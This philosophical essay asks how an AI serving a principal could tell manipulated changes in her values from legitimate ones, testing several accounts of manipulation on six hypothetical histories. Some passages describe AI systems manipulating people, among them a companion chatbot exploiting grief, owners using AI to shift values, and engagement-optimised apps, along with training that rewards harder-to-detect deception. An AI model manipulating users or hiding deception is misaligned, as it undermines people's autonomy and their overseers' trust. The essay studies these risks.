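# Manipulation, rational persuasion and legitimate changes of value

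## The question and the cases used to test the answers

Manipulation is a way of influencing people without giving them good reasons or forcing them, and most people find it objectionable. Everyday examples include guilt trips, gaslighting and emotional blackmail. Until recently, philosophers seldom studied manipulation for its own sake, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). It came up mostly in fields such as medical ethics, where a patient's consent seems invalid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. Philosophers do not generally agree on a definition.

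The lack of one becomes a practical problem for artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose an AI system acts on behalf of a person or organization, its principal. It understands the principal's values well, and then those values change. If good argument changed them, an AI that kept to the old values would be defying its principal. If someone changed them through manipulation, an AI that adopted the new values would in effect be working for the manipulator. The AI has to tell these situations apart, and it is an open question whether any philosophical account of manipulation would let it do so.

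### Corruption by accident and on purpose

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, described two problems of this kind. One concerns AIs that mean well. Researchers had found that image classifiers mislabel "adversarial examples", pictures with small alterations found by deliberate search to cause such errors. Dai suspected that human values have a similar weakness: they lead to sensible judgments in familiar conditions and nearly random ones elsewhere. A helpful AI could push people into unfamiliar conditions without intending to. It might give them power faster than their moral development could keep up, or offer them options that some part of their motivation cannot resist, as addictive games already do. It might also sincerely try to help someone work out what they most want, search through many arguments, and find one that is extremely persuasive but wrong.

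Dai's other problem concerns AIs that serve somebody else. In a world with many AIs and many owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to shift other people's values in a profitable direction. Dai thought this would be easier than protecting people from it. An AI trying to change someone's values can check whether the target has accepted the new value or begun to act in ways that benefit the owner, and machine learning does well on tasks with a test like that. Protection has no such test, because the AI would have to know how manipulation differs from useful information or honest discussion. It could cut the person off from all outside contact, but anyone who is still unsure of their values needs that contact to improve them.

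One researcher objected at the time that people, unlike image classifiers, can use slow, explicit reasoning to notice when a gut reaction is wrong. Dai agreed that reasoning and gut reactions can check each other but doubted that this would keep working under heavier pressure, since both can err in the same direction. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), a list of risks Dai has tried to make clearer to others, still includes manipulation of humans by AI, "intentional and unintentional".

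The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which products optimised for user engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs. It also cites a persuasion experiment with 76,977 participants, in which conversations with AI moved people's agreement with policy statements by about 12 percentage points. In another experiment, with 2,190 participants, three rounds of conversation lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. The report calls this second result arguably beneficial, so the power to change minds is not itself the problem. Because these experiments measured agreement with statements, they are better evidence about beliefs than about values. So far, there is little systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside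 the laboratory is widespread or works better than human manipulation.

### What the terms mean

A value change is a change in what a person cares about for its own sake. A principal can ask for something different without such a change. For example, a donor who pays for flood relief might learn that upland forests prevent floods, and start buying forests. Her goal is the same, but she has found another way to achieve it.

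Changes in what people value are ordinary. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides human preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. It draws on psychology and economics to argue that all four shift over time and that people partly build their preferences by interacting with other people, tools and institutions. Moral education deliberately tries to shape what children want, and few people think it is illegitimate in itself. An AI that treated every outside influence as illegitimate would therefore have to disregard most of what its principal has ever cared about.

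Rational persuasion works by offering reasons and evidence that the other person can assess. Coercion works by force, or by threats so serious that refusing is not a reasonable option. Manipulation lies somewhere in between, and philosophers dispute how many of the influences there count as manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview makes no threats, and gives the interviewer almost no evidence about what they are like on a normal day. It would be odd to call that manipulation, or to apply the word to a graphic photograph on a cigarette packet that contains no new information. Being neither rational persuasion nor coercion therefore does not seem enough to make an influence manipulative.

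Bengio and colleagues report one common definition of manipulation, which is influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They also report that researchers disagree about how to distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. One reason is that open influence, such as nagging by relatives, can also seem manipulative. Rival accounts variously identify manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, puts pressure on a person's weak points, induces mistakes, or comes from someone who is careless about reasons.

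All of these are answers to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the identification question of which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question, of when and why manipulation is wrong, is separate, because identifying an influence as manipulative doesn't settle whether it was wrong. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving, an interrogator, plays on her emotions until she reveals its location. Irving has plainly manipulated her, and most people would say that he was justified. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. Others hold that there is only a presumption against manipulation, which lapses altogether in some situations, so that Irving would have nothing to regret.

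Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would merge the question of what manipulation is with the question of whether it is wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood argues against such definitions because he thinks moral argument should start from objective facts about a situation, which then give us reasons to condemn it. For an AI, the definition would also create a practical problem. If "manipulative" just meant "wrongful", the AI would have to settle the ethics of what the influencer did before it could recognise manipulation, so calling the influence manipulative would not help it decide whether the influence was wrong. Whether a value loses its claim on the AI because manipulation produced it is a separate question.

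### Restraint and judgement

An AI may need a concept of manipulation to restrain its own influence on people or to judge a change in someone that has already happened. Most existing rules concern restraint. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), for example, Anthropic tells its Claude models to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It describes manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Anthropic also states that these honesty norms cover only Claude's own assertions, so they give Claude no method for deciding whether someone else has manipulated a user.

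Judging a past change of values is harder for an AI than judging its own words as it chooses them. An AI choosing its words can examine them and the alternatives, and it can usually drop a doubtful appeal without losing much. An AI looking back at someone else's influence has only the traces that survive. It also has no safe default, since following the new values and refusing to follow them may both be serious mistakes.

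In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. They wanted to find out how often the AI left users with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not authentically theirs, or with actions that did not fit their values. Because a transcript does not usually reveal a person's authentic values, they mainly measured the potential for such harm, for example by rating how far a user handed moral judgements over to the AI. They also searched for signs that harm had actually occurred, such as a user coming back to express regret. They found such signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, of distorted actions in 0.018%, and of distorted value judgements in none.

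Sharma and colleagues caution that finding no cases does not show there were none. I agree, and I think the zero reflects the method more than the users, because people can report regretting a message but may see nothing to regret if their values have changed.

### Mara's six histories

Mara runs a charitable foundation, and an AI manages its money. For years she devoted that money to disaster relief. She now wants the AI to spend it on old forests, which she has come to value for their own sake and more than relief. The six histories below differ only in how she came to this view. In each, she gives the AI the same instruction and means it. She is not saying it to please anyone, and she would stand by it in private.

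1. A friend's argument: a friend gives Mara sound arguments for protecting old forests, together with balanced evidence that includes the best case for disaster relief. She thinks it over for some weeks and changes her mind.
2. Selected facts: a campaigner tells Mara nothing but true facts, each of them chosen because it favours forests. She hears a lot about species that live nowhere else, and nothing about what the same money does after an earthquake.
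3. A video feed: Mara watches videos on an app whose recommendation system is tuned for watch time, and the feed gradually fills up with forest films. Nobody intends her to care about forests, but after some months she does.
4. Nagging: Mara's relatives openly nag her about forests and threaten to withdraw their affection if she keeps putting relief first. She gives in to keep the peace, and in time comes to hold their view as her own.
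5. Exploited grief: a companion chatbot ties the cause of the forests to Mara's grief for her father. It brings them up when she misses him most, until turning away from them would feel like losing him again.
6. A month in the forest: Mara spends a month in an old forest and comes to love it. Nobody gives her an argument, and she could not offer one herself.

Four of these cases are fairly clear. The friend and the month in the forest look legitimate, while the relatives and the chatbot look manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nagging and threatening to withdraw friendship among the tactics people ordinarily call manipulation, and the relatives' threat falls short of coercion because Mara could reasonably refuse. The campaigner and the video feed are harder, and careful people may well disagree about them. A good enough theory could give grounds for revising any of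 these verdicts, but anyone defending a theory on which the chatbot is legitimate or the friend is manipulative would need to justify that result.

It is also useful to compare the histories in pairs. The friend and the campaigner both say only true things, but they differ in what they leave out. The campaigner and the feed both give Mara a lopsided picture, but only the campaigner intends to. The feed and the month in the forest are perhaps the most awkward pair. Both work through long exposure, without argument and without anyone trying to influence her, yet many people find the feed suspect and almost nobody objects to the forest. An account of manipulation ought to explain either why the two cases differ or why they only seem to.

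### What a usable criterion has to do

A criterion that Mara's AI could rely on must sort the clear cases correctly, require only evidence available to the AI, avoid presupposing which values are right, and still work against an influencer who knows the criterion.

A criterion can fail on the clear cases by being too strict or too permissive. If it counted the influence of the friend and the month in the forest as illegitimate, it would freeze Mara's values as they were on the day she switched the AI on. Accepting the influence of the relatives and the chatbot would let the foundation's money go to whoever applied the most pressure.

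The limit on evidence is included because a definition can be correct and still be useless to the AI. Mara's AI may have the foundation's letters, years of grant decisions and whatever Mara chooses to tell it, while Sharma and colleagues could look only at single conversations. But they could read every word of the conversation where the influence took place, and Mara's AI probably did not hear her friend make the case for forests. It also has no access to the campaigner's intentions. If a criterion depends on facts like these, the AI can only guess whether it is met.

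Neutrality about values matters even if the AI knows that disaster relief is the better cause. If it counted Mara's change of heart as evidence that something had gone wrong, it would be enforcing its own view of what matters and no longer serving Mara. Her own values cannot settle the matter either, because the change is a loss by her old values, since money leaves the victims of disasters, but a gain by her new ones. The natural solution is a process criterion, which tests how a value came about and not what the value is. The six cases assume nothing about whether forests or relief deserve the money, and a good criterion should give the same verdicts if Mara had moved from forests to relief. Sharma and colleagues build the same symmetry into their example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. They count it as a distortion if an AI pressures that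 person into ranking economic needs above the environment "or vice versa".

The last requirement comes from Dai's second problem. An influencer who knows the criterion will look for tactics it doesn't rule out. If the AI checks only for false statements, a campaigner can use carefully chosen true ones instead. A similar problem can arise in training. Bengio and colleagues warn that attempts to train models to be truthful can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect. This requirement is also hard to reconcile with the limit on evidence. A careful influencer can avoid leaving most of the signs that an AI can easily observe, such as threats or falsehoods in a message. An influencer's real intentions are much harder to change just to pass a test, but Mara's AI cannot observe them.

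## Manipulation as influence that bypasses reason

People often describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Rational persuasion works through a person's reason, so it is natural to think manipulation works around it. If a message on a cinema screen, too brief for anyone to notice, could make the audience buy cola, it would fit this description, and most people would call it manipulation. The idea is a process criterion, so it would also suit Mara's AI.

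Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, writes that if philosophers have a dominant view of manipulation, it is that manipulation always bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Gorin takes these to be the abilities to check one's beliefs against the basic rules of logic, weigh options against one's beliefs and values, revise those beliefs and values in light of new information, and act on one's judgement about what there is most reason to do.

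Bypassing reason could mean that the person never deliberates, or that she deliberates but something other than a reason affects the outcome. Which influences count as bypassing reason also depends on whether an emotion can be a response to reasons.

### Behaviour without deliberation

An influence literally bypasses reason when it produces behaviour without any input from deliberation. Subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning would all do this if they worked as well as people imagine, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their popular reputation as wildly exaggerated. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) repeats a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist known for his work on conditioning. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he took a step towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true,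 their attention probably changed where he stood without his deliberating about it.

The philosopher Eric Cave also counts some influence through unconscious motives as manipulation. In his example, two people are on their way to a play that one of them would rather miss. The reluctant one sets off the other's compulsive urge to check the stove, and they turn back. Cave calls this "motive manipulation" because it works on a motive that is not among the other person's concerns, the things she consciously favours. He does not claim that all manipulation works this way.

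Most manipulation does not bypass reason. Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure leave the target able to deliberate, and she may do so at length before giving in. If manipulation had to bypass deliberation completely, Mara's relatives would not have manipulated her, because she knew what they were threatening and decided to keep the peace.

An AI could still treat literal bypassing as sufficient for suspicion, though not necessary. If it learned that someone had hypnotised Mara into caring about forests, it would have good reason to doubt the new value. But it would rarely learn of such a thing, and it could conclude almost nothing from the absence of hypnosis.

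### Non-rational influences on deliberation

On a looser definition, the target still deliberates, but something non-rational distorts her deliberation. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This comes closer to Mara's situation because it covers the adoption of goals as well as single choices.

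However, the definition is far too broad if every non-rational influence counts. It would then cover dressing up for an interview and putting graphic photographs on cigarette packets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it would also cover many appeals to the Golden Rule, because asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of an action may work more on their feelings than on their grasp of the facts. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, calls the definition "hugely overinclusive" and adds the examples of smiling at a clerk before asking for service and patting a discouraged colleague on the shoulder. Cohen thinks that turning up to an interview in whatever one felt like wearing that morning would be silly and perhaps disrespectful.

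The original problem remains if we accept these results and use "manipulation" as a neutral word, so that a smile is a harmless kind of manipulation. We would still have to say what separates harmless manipulation from the objectionable kind, and Mara's AI would still need to know which non-rational influences to discount.

### Emotions that fit

Perhaps it is a mistake to treat feelings as the opposite of reasons, since fear can fit a danger and guilt can fit a wrong. If responding with a fitting emotion is a way of using reason, then the cigarette photograph does not bypass reason, because it makes the risk feel about as serious as it is. Appealing to the Golden Rule doesn't bypass reason either, because imagining someone else's pain is a sensible way to find out why it matters.

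This is the most plausible form of the idea, but it depends on knowing which emotions fit the situation. Gorin describes officials who want a new law because it will tighten their grip on power and enrich their patrons. They spread frightening statements through a compliant media before pushing for the bill, which passes with little opposition. This looks like a clear case of manipulation, but to show that the public's fear was out of proportion, one would need to know how great the danger was and how far the law would reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that asking which emotional appeals are manipulative is close to asking which influences are manipulative, which is the question the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

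It is harder to judge whether a value fits its object than whether a response to a danger does, because there is at least evidence about the size of a danger. Whether love for forests fits them depends on whether forests are worth loving. An AI that tried to settle that question before accepting Mara's instruction would be judging her new value, not the process that led to it.

### A politician who quotes Scripture

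The cases so far show how hard it is to pick out the non-rational influences that manipulate people. Gorin raises a different problem, with a case in which manipulation works only because its targets reason. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Jones, a candidate for US president, needs the support of religious conservatives. He regularly cites Scripture when he argues for his policies, although he is very sceptical about God and the Bible.
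2. Some religious conservatives vote for him largely because of these references. It is plausible that he has manipulated them.
3. The references work because these voters draw a conclusion from them. They conclude that Jones is like them in a way that matters, which, given their beliefs and values, gives them an apparent reason to vote for him.
4. Drawing that conclusion uses their rational capacities. If Jones had thought them incapable of it, he would not have bothered with the references.
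5. So Jones has manipulated these voters without bypassing their rational capacities.

The second step is the easiest to resist, since one could argue that Jones deceives the voters without manipulating them. But many philosophers count deception as a form of manipulation, and it would be strange for a definition to include guilt trips but exclude what Jones does. Widening reason to include fitting emotions does not help either, since it only adds ways for an influence to engage reason.

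A more natural reply is that Jones subverts the voters' reason instead of bypassing it. They do reason, but he makes their reasoning go wrong. Gorin considers several versions of this reply. In one, the manipulator causes a state, such as panic or a compulsion, in which the target can't reason properly. That covers the stove and the frightening statements, but Jones's voters may be calm. Other versions depend on whether the influence leads people away from what they have reason to do. Manipulation then becomes a matter of causing mistakes, and the idea of bypassing reason adds nothing to the account.

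### Arguments rarely work alone

Both the bypassing definition and Gorin's objection to it assume that we can tell when an influence works through reasoning. Cohen doubts that we can do this in ordinary conversation. The sentence "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a cynical remark to someone who plainly cannot do it. The speaker's tone and manner determine which of these it is, and a listener cannot assess tone and manner the way they would assess an argument. Cohen argues that if influence through tone bypasses reason, then all language is manipulation.

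In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) reviews the many ways people influence each other and concludes more generally that rational persuasion and non-argumentative influence are often two aspects of the same thing, so it makes little sense to identify manipulation by contrasting them.

Even the friend who argued with Mara about forests influenced her by more than argument. Mara also heard how much her friend cared, and she listened because she trusted her friend. Without that trust, she might never have spent several weeks thinking about the arguments. It would be hard to say how much of the change came from the arguments alone, and odd to say that the friendship had contaminated them.

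Cohen's conclusion may be slightly too strong. Researchers can separate the wording of a message from its content by varying only the wording. But such experiments show how wording affects groups of people on average. Mara heard her friend once, in one tone of voice, and nobody can repeat the conversation in a different tone.

### Framing and nudges

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a doctor tells them that 90% of patients survive it than that 10% die, although the two statements contain the same information. In Gorin's hypothetical case, a 90-year-old woman with no more than six months to live demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. Her doctor thinks it would be futile and has no intention of providing it, but does not want to hurt her by saying so. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not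 survive the treatment. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it.

Gorin thinks the doctor has manipulated her, although he said nothing false, caused no panic and only exploited a tendency she already had. A doctor might use the same framing technique to help a severely depressed patient reach the decision that fits her own considered judgement. Gorin counts this as manipulation too, but does not consider it wrong.

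Framing is one kind of nudge. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term for subtle, non-coercive influences that lead people to make better choices, such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. *Nudges in a post-truth world* (Levy, 2017) sets out the main objection, which is that nudges seem to bypass reason. On this view, people owe each other a kind of respect as rational agents, and they show it by giving each other reasons. Nudges seem instead to exploit features of human psychology, such as the tendency to stick with a default.

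Defenders of nudges reply that some framing is unavoidable. A doctor has to give either the survival rate or the death rate, or give both and put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man travelling to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He cannot help bumping into people, but he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. The fact that some bumping was inevitable does not excuse this. Similarly, people cannot avoid influencing each other in some non-rational ways, but this does not entitle them to pick whichever influence gets them what they want.

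The subway reply seems right, but it places the fault in the influencer's mind rather than the target's. A deliberate bump can push the rival exactly as an accidental one would. Suppose one patient hears the death rate because her doctor wants to discourage her, while another reads the same figure in a leaflet whose author never thought about framing. The wording may affect both patients identically. If it does, and only the first was manipulated, the difference must lie in what the doctor was trying to do, because the wording bypassed either both patients' reason or neither's. An AI would not find the doctor's aim by examining the patient's decision.

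### Do nudges give reasons?

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, rejects the assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. Levy argues that a default or a prominent position often works as an implicit recommendation, and that it is rational to give weight to recommendations. In one experiment, lung specialists read a description of a patient, and 54% said they would order a CT scan. Other specialists learned that someone had already ordered the scan but it had not yet taken place. If the earlier order made no difference, about 46% should have cancelled it, but only 29% did. The researchers attributed this to bias because they thought only the clinical facts should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is also evidence about what the patient needs.

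Levy makes a similar point about the choice of messenger. In one study, corrections of myths about Barack Obama's policies worked on conservatives when they came from a conservative think tank and a conservative news channel. Nobody can check everything for themselves, so relying on signs that a speaker is competent and means well is part of how people reason. Picking a messenger to suit the audience therefore need not be a trick, though it may look like one. Replying to a critic in *Nudges to reason*, Levy (2017) accepts at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways and circumstances. If so, knowing which psychological mechanism a nudge works through is not enough to tell whether it is objectionable.

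In *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, Douglas doubts that people usually respond to nudges as recommendations. To recognise a recommendation, a person must be somewhat sensitive to whether anyone is making one. Douglas imagines someone who assumes that every receipt she finds on the ground was left there to recommend the shop. On the rare occasions when one was, she is right only by luck. People may respond to many nudges with the same insensitivity to whether anyone is recommending anything. In one study Douglas cites, putting healthier food in a more prominent place was equally effective whether or not the experimenters disclosed their motives. Only 3 of 91 participants could correctly identify the nudge afterwards.

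Douglas also argues that defences of nudging may prove too much. One defence holds that nudges treat people as rational agents because they work through quick, automatic processes that usually serve people well. Suppose that prisoners have been drinking too little, so staff spray a hormone into the cafeteria air to make them thirsty. Thirst also usually serves people well, but it is hard to believe that the staff are treating the prisoners as rational agents.

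If Levy is right, bypassing is rare, and a badly chosen default is objectionable for the same reason as a lie, because it gives people bad reasons. If Douglas is right, bypassing may be common, and the people affected will seldom notice it. On the evidence Douglas cites, Levy has not shown that most nudges work by giving reasons. But the dispute suggests asking whether the person would have responded differently if there had been no good reason to respond, which is a better test than asking whether the influence was an argument.

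### Testing the idea on Mara

The strongest version of the idea combines this test with the wider view of reason. On that version, an influence bypasses Mara's reason if it changes her values through something other than reasons or fitting emotions, so that she would have changed just as much even if she had had no good reason to.

The friend's influence is legitimate by this standard, since Mara weighed the best case for disaster relief and would presumably have stayed with relief if the friend's arguments had been poor. The campaigner's influence is legitimate too, because each fact about forests is a genuine reason to value them and Mara can assess it. Leaving out facts about earthquakes gives her a one-sided picture but does not bypass her reason.

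The relatives' threat gives Mara a real reason to give in, so it doesn't bypass her reasoning when she does. Her reasoning is bypassed later, when she starts to hold their view as her own, because the prospect of losing their affection is no reason to think that forests matter. The account therefore classifies the case as manipulation, as expected, but on grounds that would also count many innocent changes as manipulation. Someone who adopts a new country's customs to fit in may come to cherish them without anyone having manipulated her.

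How far the other three histories bypass reason depends on which emotions fit. Mara's grief is a fitting response to her father's death, and people often honour the dead by supporting causes they cared about. If her father had spent his life planting trees, the chatbot's appeal might have bypassed her reason less than it seems to. Her love after a month in the forest fits only if forests deserve it. The video feed might have produced the same love by showing her the same trees, or through repetition alone. Levy notes that repeating a claim can make it seem more plausible, and something similar could happen with a value.

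So the AI cannot judge the chatbot, or even the month in the forest, until it has decided what forests are worth. Deciding that first breaks the requirement not to presuppose which values are right. The AI could drop the question of fit and treat all emotion as non-rational, but then the month in the forest would count as bypassing Mara's reason, and the criterion would misclassify a clear case.

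### What the AI would have to know

To say that an influence bypassed Mara's reason, the AI would need to know what moved her. A log of her conversations with the chatbot would contain every mention of her father, but the AI couldn't tell from the log whether those messages changed her mind or whether she was already coming to value forests for some other reason. It would have to know what she would have come to value if the chatbot had never linked forests to her father.

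Asking Mara what changed her values would be of limited help, because people are often unaware of what influenced them. If the video feed changed her values, she might sincerely offer good arguments for forests, even though she learned those arguments only afterwards. If a month in the forest changed them, she might have no argument to offer, even though the change was legitimate. An AI that judged these changes by the reasons she could give would probably accept the one caused by the feed and reject the one caused by the forest.

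The AI could instead put the case for disaster relief to her again and see whether she responds to it. This needs only evidence the AI can get. But it would show how open she is to reasons now, which may differ from how open she was when her values changed. People can also be stubborn about commitments they reached by careful thought. And the AI would have to choose what to tell her first and how to phrase it, so the test would itself be a framed message from an influencer.

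An influencer who knew the criterion could easily get around it. The chatbot could add sound arguments for forests to its conversations about Mara's father, which would make the log look more like a record of what her friend said. The mixture would not seem unusual, since argument and other kinds of influence usually occur together. The chatbot could also imitate the signs of competence and goodwill that people sensibly rely on.

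An influencer also wouldn't always need to disguise anything. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while someone is nudging them. This creates its own danger, Parmer argues, because a designer who can predict how people will reason can arrange their choices so that they guide themselves towards the designer's ends. Someone who changed Mara's values in this way would rely on her reason throughout.

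## Manipulation as hidden influence

Some philosophers and political theorists have concluded that manipulation is hidden influence. For example, a designer can arrange people's choices so that they reason their way to the designer's own ends, without bypassing anyone's reason. This seems wrong because they don't know about the arrangement and might choose differently if they did. Similarly, Jones, the candidate who quotes Scripture without believing in it, hides his scepticism from voters who reason well enough from what they can see.

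### What has to be hidden

An early definition of this kind comes from the political theorist Alan Ware. As Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, sets it out, one person manipulates another if four conditions hold:

1. The influencer changes what the target chooses, the target's reasons for choosing it or the weight of those reasons, or the target's "tastes, lifestyle, values".
2. The influencer does this by limiting or structuring the target's alternatives, for example by withholding information.
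3. The target doesn't know, or doesn't understand, how the influencer is affecting their choices.
4. We would normally hold someone in the influencer's position morally responsible for the results.

The mention of values makes this definition fit Mara's case unusually well, since many others cover only decisions or behaviour.

Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, thinks it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour only because that person is unaware of the chain. The influence has to depend on the person's ignorance, whereas Ware's third condition requires only that the ignorance be present.

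The most influential recent version of the hidden-influence view is in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019). They define manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. These weaknesses include common biases and an individual's particular fears and hopes. An influence is covert if the target isn't conscious of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The second condition rules out cases where the target simply wasn't paying attention, such as when a reader fails to notice that an obvious advertisement is one.

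All these definitions require the influence itself to be hidden, while others require only that the influencer's intention be hidden. Othello, for example, knows that Iago is advising him but thinks Iago is his friend. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. Whitfield (2022), in *On the concept of political manipulation*, requires slightly less, namely that the influencer use methods that obscure the intention and make it deniable.

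### Why secrecy might matter

People are always under many influences but don't constantly feel manipulated. Susser and colleagues' explanation is that we can usually notice an influence, understand it and allow for it. Someone who knows that a shop assistant earns commission, for example, can discount the assistant's enthusiasm. A hidden influence escapes this scrutiny, so the target acts for reasons they cannot recognise. Susser and colleagues think this is why people who find out afterwards feel "played". Many theories hold that autonomy requires some critical reflection on one's own motives, and people cannot reflect on a motive if they cannot see its source.

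Unlike the bypassing account, the idea also explains how a doctor who quotes a death rate to discourage a patient differs from a leaflet that gives the same figure. The difference is that the doctor has a purpose the patient can't see.

Another attraction of the hidden-influence account is that secrecy distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuaders need their targets to follow the argument, and people who make threats need their victims to understand them. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the account but thinks this is the best thing about it. If the influence isn't hidden, a target who goes along with it does so either willingly, in which case it is hard to say what is wrong, or unwillingly, in which case it starts to look like coercion.

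This view has a more practical advantage for Mara's AI. The AI would only have to decide what she knew about the influences on her and whether knowing more would have made a difference, not whether her love of forests is fitting.

### Manipulation in plain sight

But a lot of manipulation is not hidden. The philosopher Anne Barnhill describes a father who thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Janice may know exactly what he is doing. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen 2023) discusses another of Barnhill's cases, in which one parent wins an argument about a family holiday by calling out to ask the children who wants to go camping.

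Klenk describes a case that comes closer to a change of values. Zaire works in online marketing and is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had not planned to have children and tries hard to ignore what she recognises as marketing, but she begins to have doubts.

One way to defend the view that manipulation is hidden influence is to classify cases where the target sees the influence as something else. In a note to *The Concept of Manipulation* (1981), Ware considers a parent who says, "I knew what little B was trying to get me to do", and complains that the child knows how to manipulate both parents. Ware replies that the child may have blackmailed the parent but did not manipulate them. A parent who understood what was happening can't use manipulation as an excuse for giving in.

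Bělohrad goes further and treats open cases as coercion. Cohen shows that this works badly for seduction. If open seduction were coercion, an adulterer could escape all blame by proving that somebody had openly seduced him. Drug companies that send attractive sales representatives to doctors would be coercing them, although the doctors know why the representatives are there and could easily say no. Knowing about an influence also normally gives people more control over how they respond, so if the open version of a tactic were coercive, the secret version ought to be even more so.

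Cohen is right about coercion, but that doesn't refute Ware's point about responsibility. Janice could see the pressure and so had a chance to resist it, unlike the target of a well-hidden trick. But this difference doesn't seem large enough to show that nobody manipulated her.

Susser and colleagues suspect that in most cases of apparently open manipulation, someone is trying and failing to hide a tactic. Strictly speaking, they say, a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware of what is going on. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices it. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, then on this view there was no manipulation, although the salesman did exactly what he would have done to a less observant customer. Klenk also worries that the view makes victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation,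 and that governments might then educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would avoid this.

Klenk's objection matters less for Mara's AI than for ethics in general. The AI has to work out whether a tactic changed Mara's values, not whether to blame the salesman. If she saw through the tactic and it failed, there is no change to discount. The cases of Janice and Zaire are harder, because they may see through the tactic and change their minds anyway.

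Requiring the intention to be hidden, rather than the influence, doesn't help with these cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone is open about wanting one. The nagging also doesn't depend on the teenager being able to deny it, which Whitfield's definition would require.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022) mention a more promising reply in *Online manipulation*, that there may be two ways of knowing about an influence. Someone can know in a detached way that a social network is manipulating them, yet stop being aware of it while absorbed in the screen. The same might be true of Zaire, and of Mara when her relatives nagged her. She knew about their threats but probably did not notice when she went from giving in to agreeing.

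This reply saves the account but makes it too broad. People seldom notice the moment when they come to care about something, whatever the cause, and Mara would not have noticed it in the forest either. If an unnoticed change is enough, most of the ways in which people acquire values count as manipulation.

### Secrets that do no harm

Much hidden influence is also unobjectionable. Klenk mentions a nurse who assists at an operation while the patient pays no attention to what the nurse does. Cohen notes that a customer does not manipulate a vendor merely by not saying why they want the product. These examples don't count against Susser and colleagues' account, because the nurse and the customer aren't exploiting a weakness.

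The case of a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle is harder to dismiss. The parent lets go of the saddle without telling the child. The parent means to keep this secret, it works only because the child doesn't know, and it takes advantage of the child's habit of trusting that someone is holding on. A defender of the hidden-influence view could call this justified manipulation. Susser and colleagues similarly find it plausibly manipulative for cafeterias to put healthy food at eye level, but allow that the benefits might justify it.

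That position is consistent, but it weakens the link that the AI needs between a hidden influence and a value it should distrust. The child's new confidence is well founded, however it came about. Klenk and Hancock make a related argument in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, replying to Susser and colleagues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous. They argue that we have to test whether a technology has reduced anybody's autonomy. If an AI discovered a secret influence on Mara, it would have a reason to look more closely, but not yet a reason to ignore what she wants.

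### The disclosure test

If secrecy is what makes an influence manipulative, one can test for manipulation by imagining that the influence was not secret. Strudler's definition leads one to ask whether the influence would still have worked if the target had known how it worked. One can also ask whether the influencer would have been willing to tell the target. Bělohrad prefers to ask whether the manipulator could be truly explicit about her intentions.

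The two questions can have different answers. Mara's relatives are happy to tell her what they are doing, and already have. A kind friend might be too embarrassed to admit planning a conversation in advance, even if Mara would not have minded.

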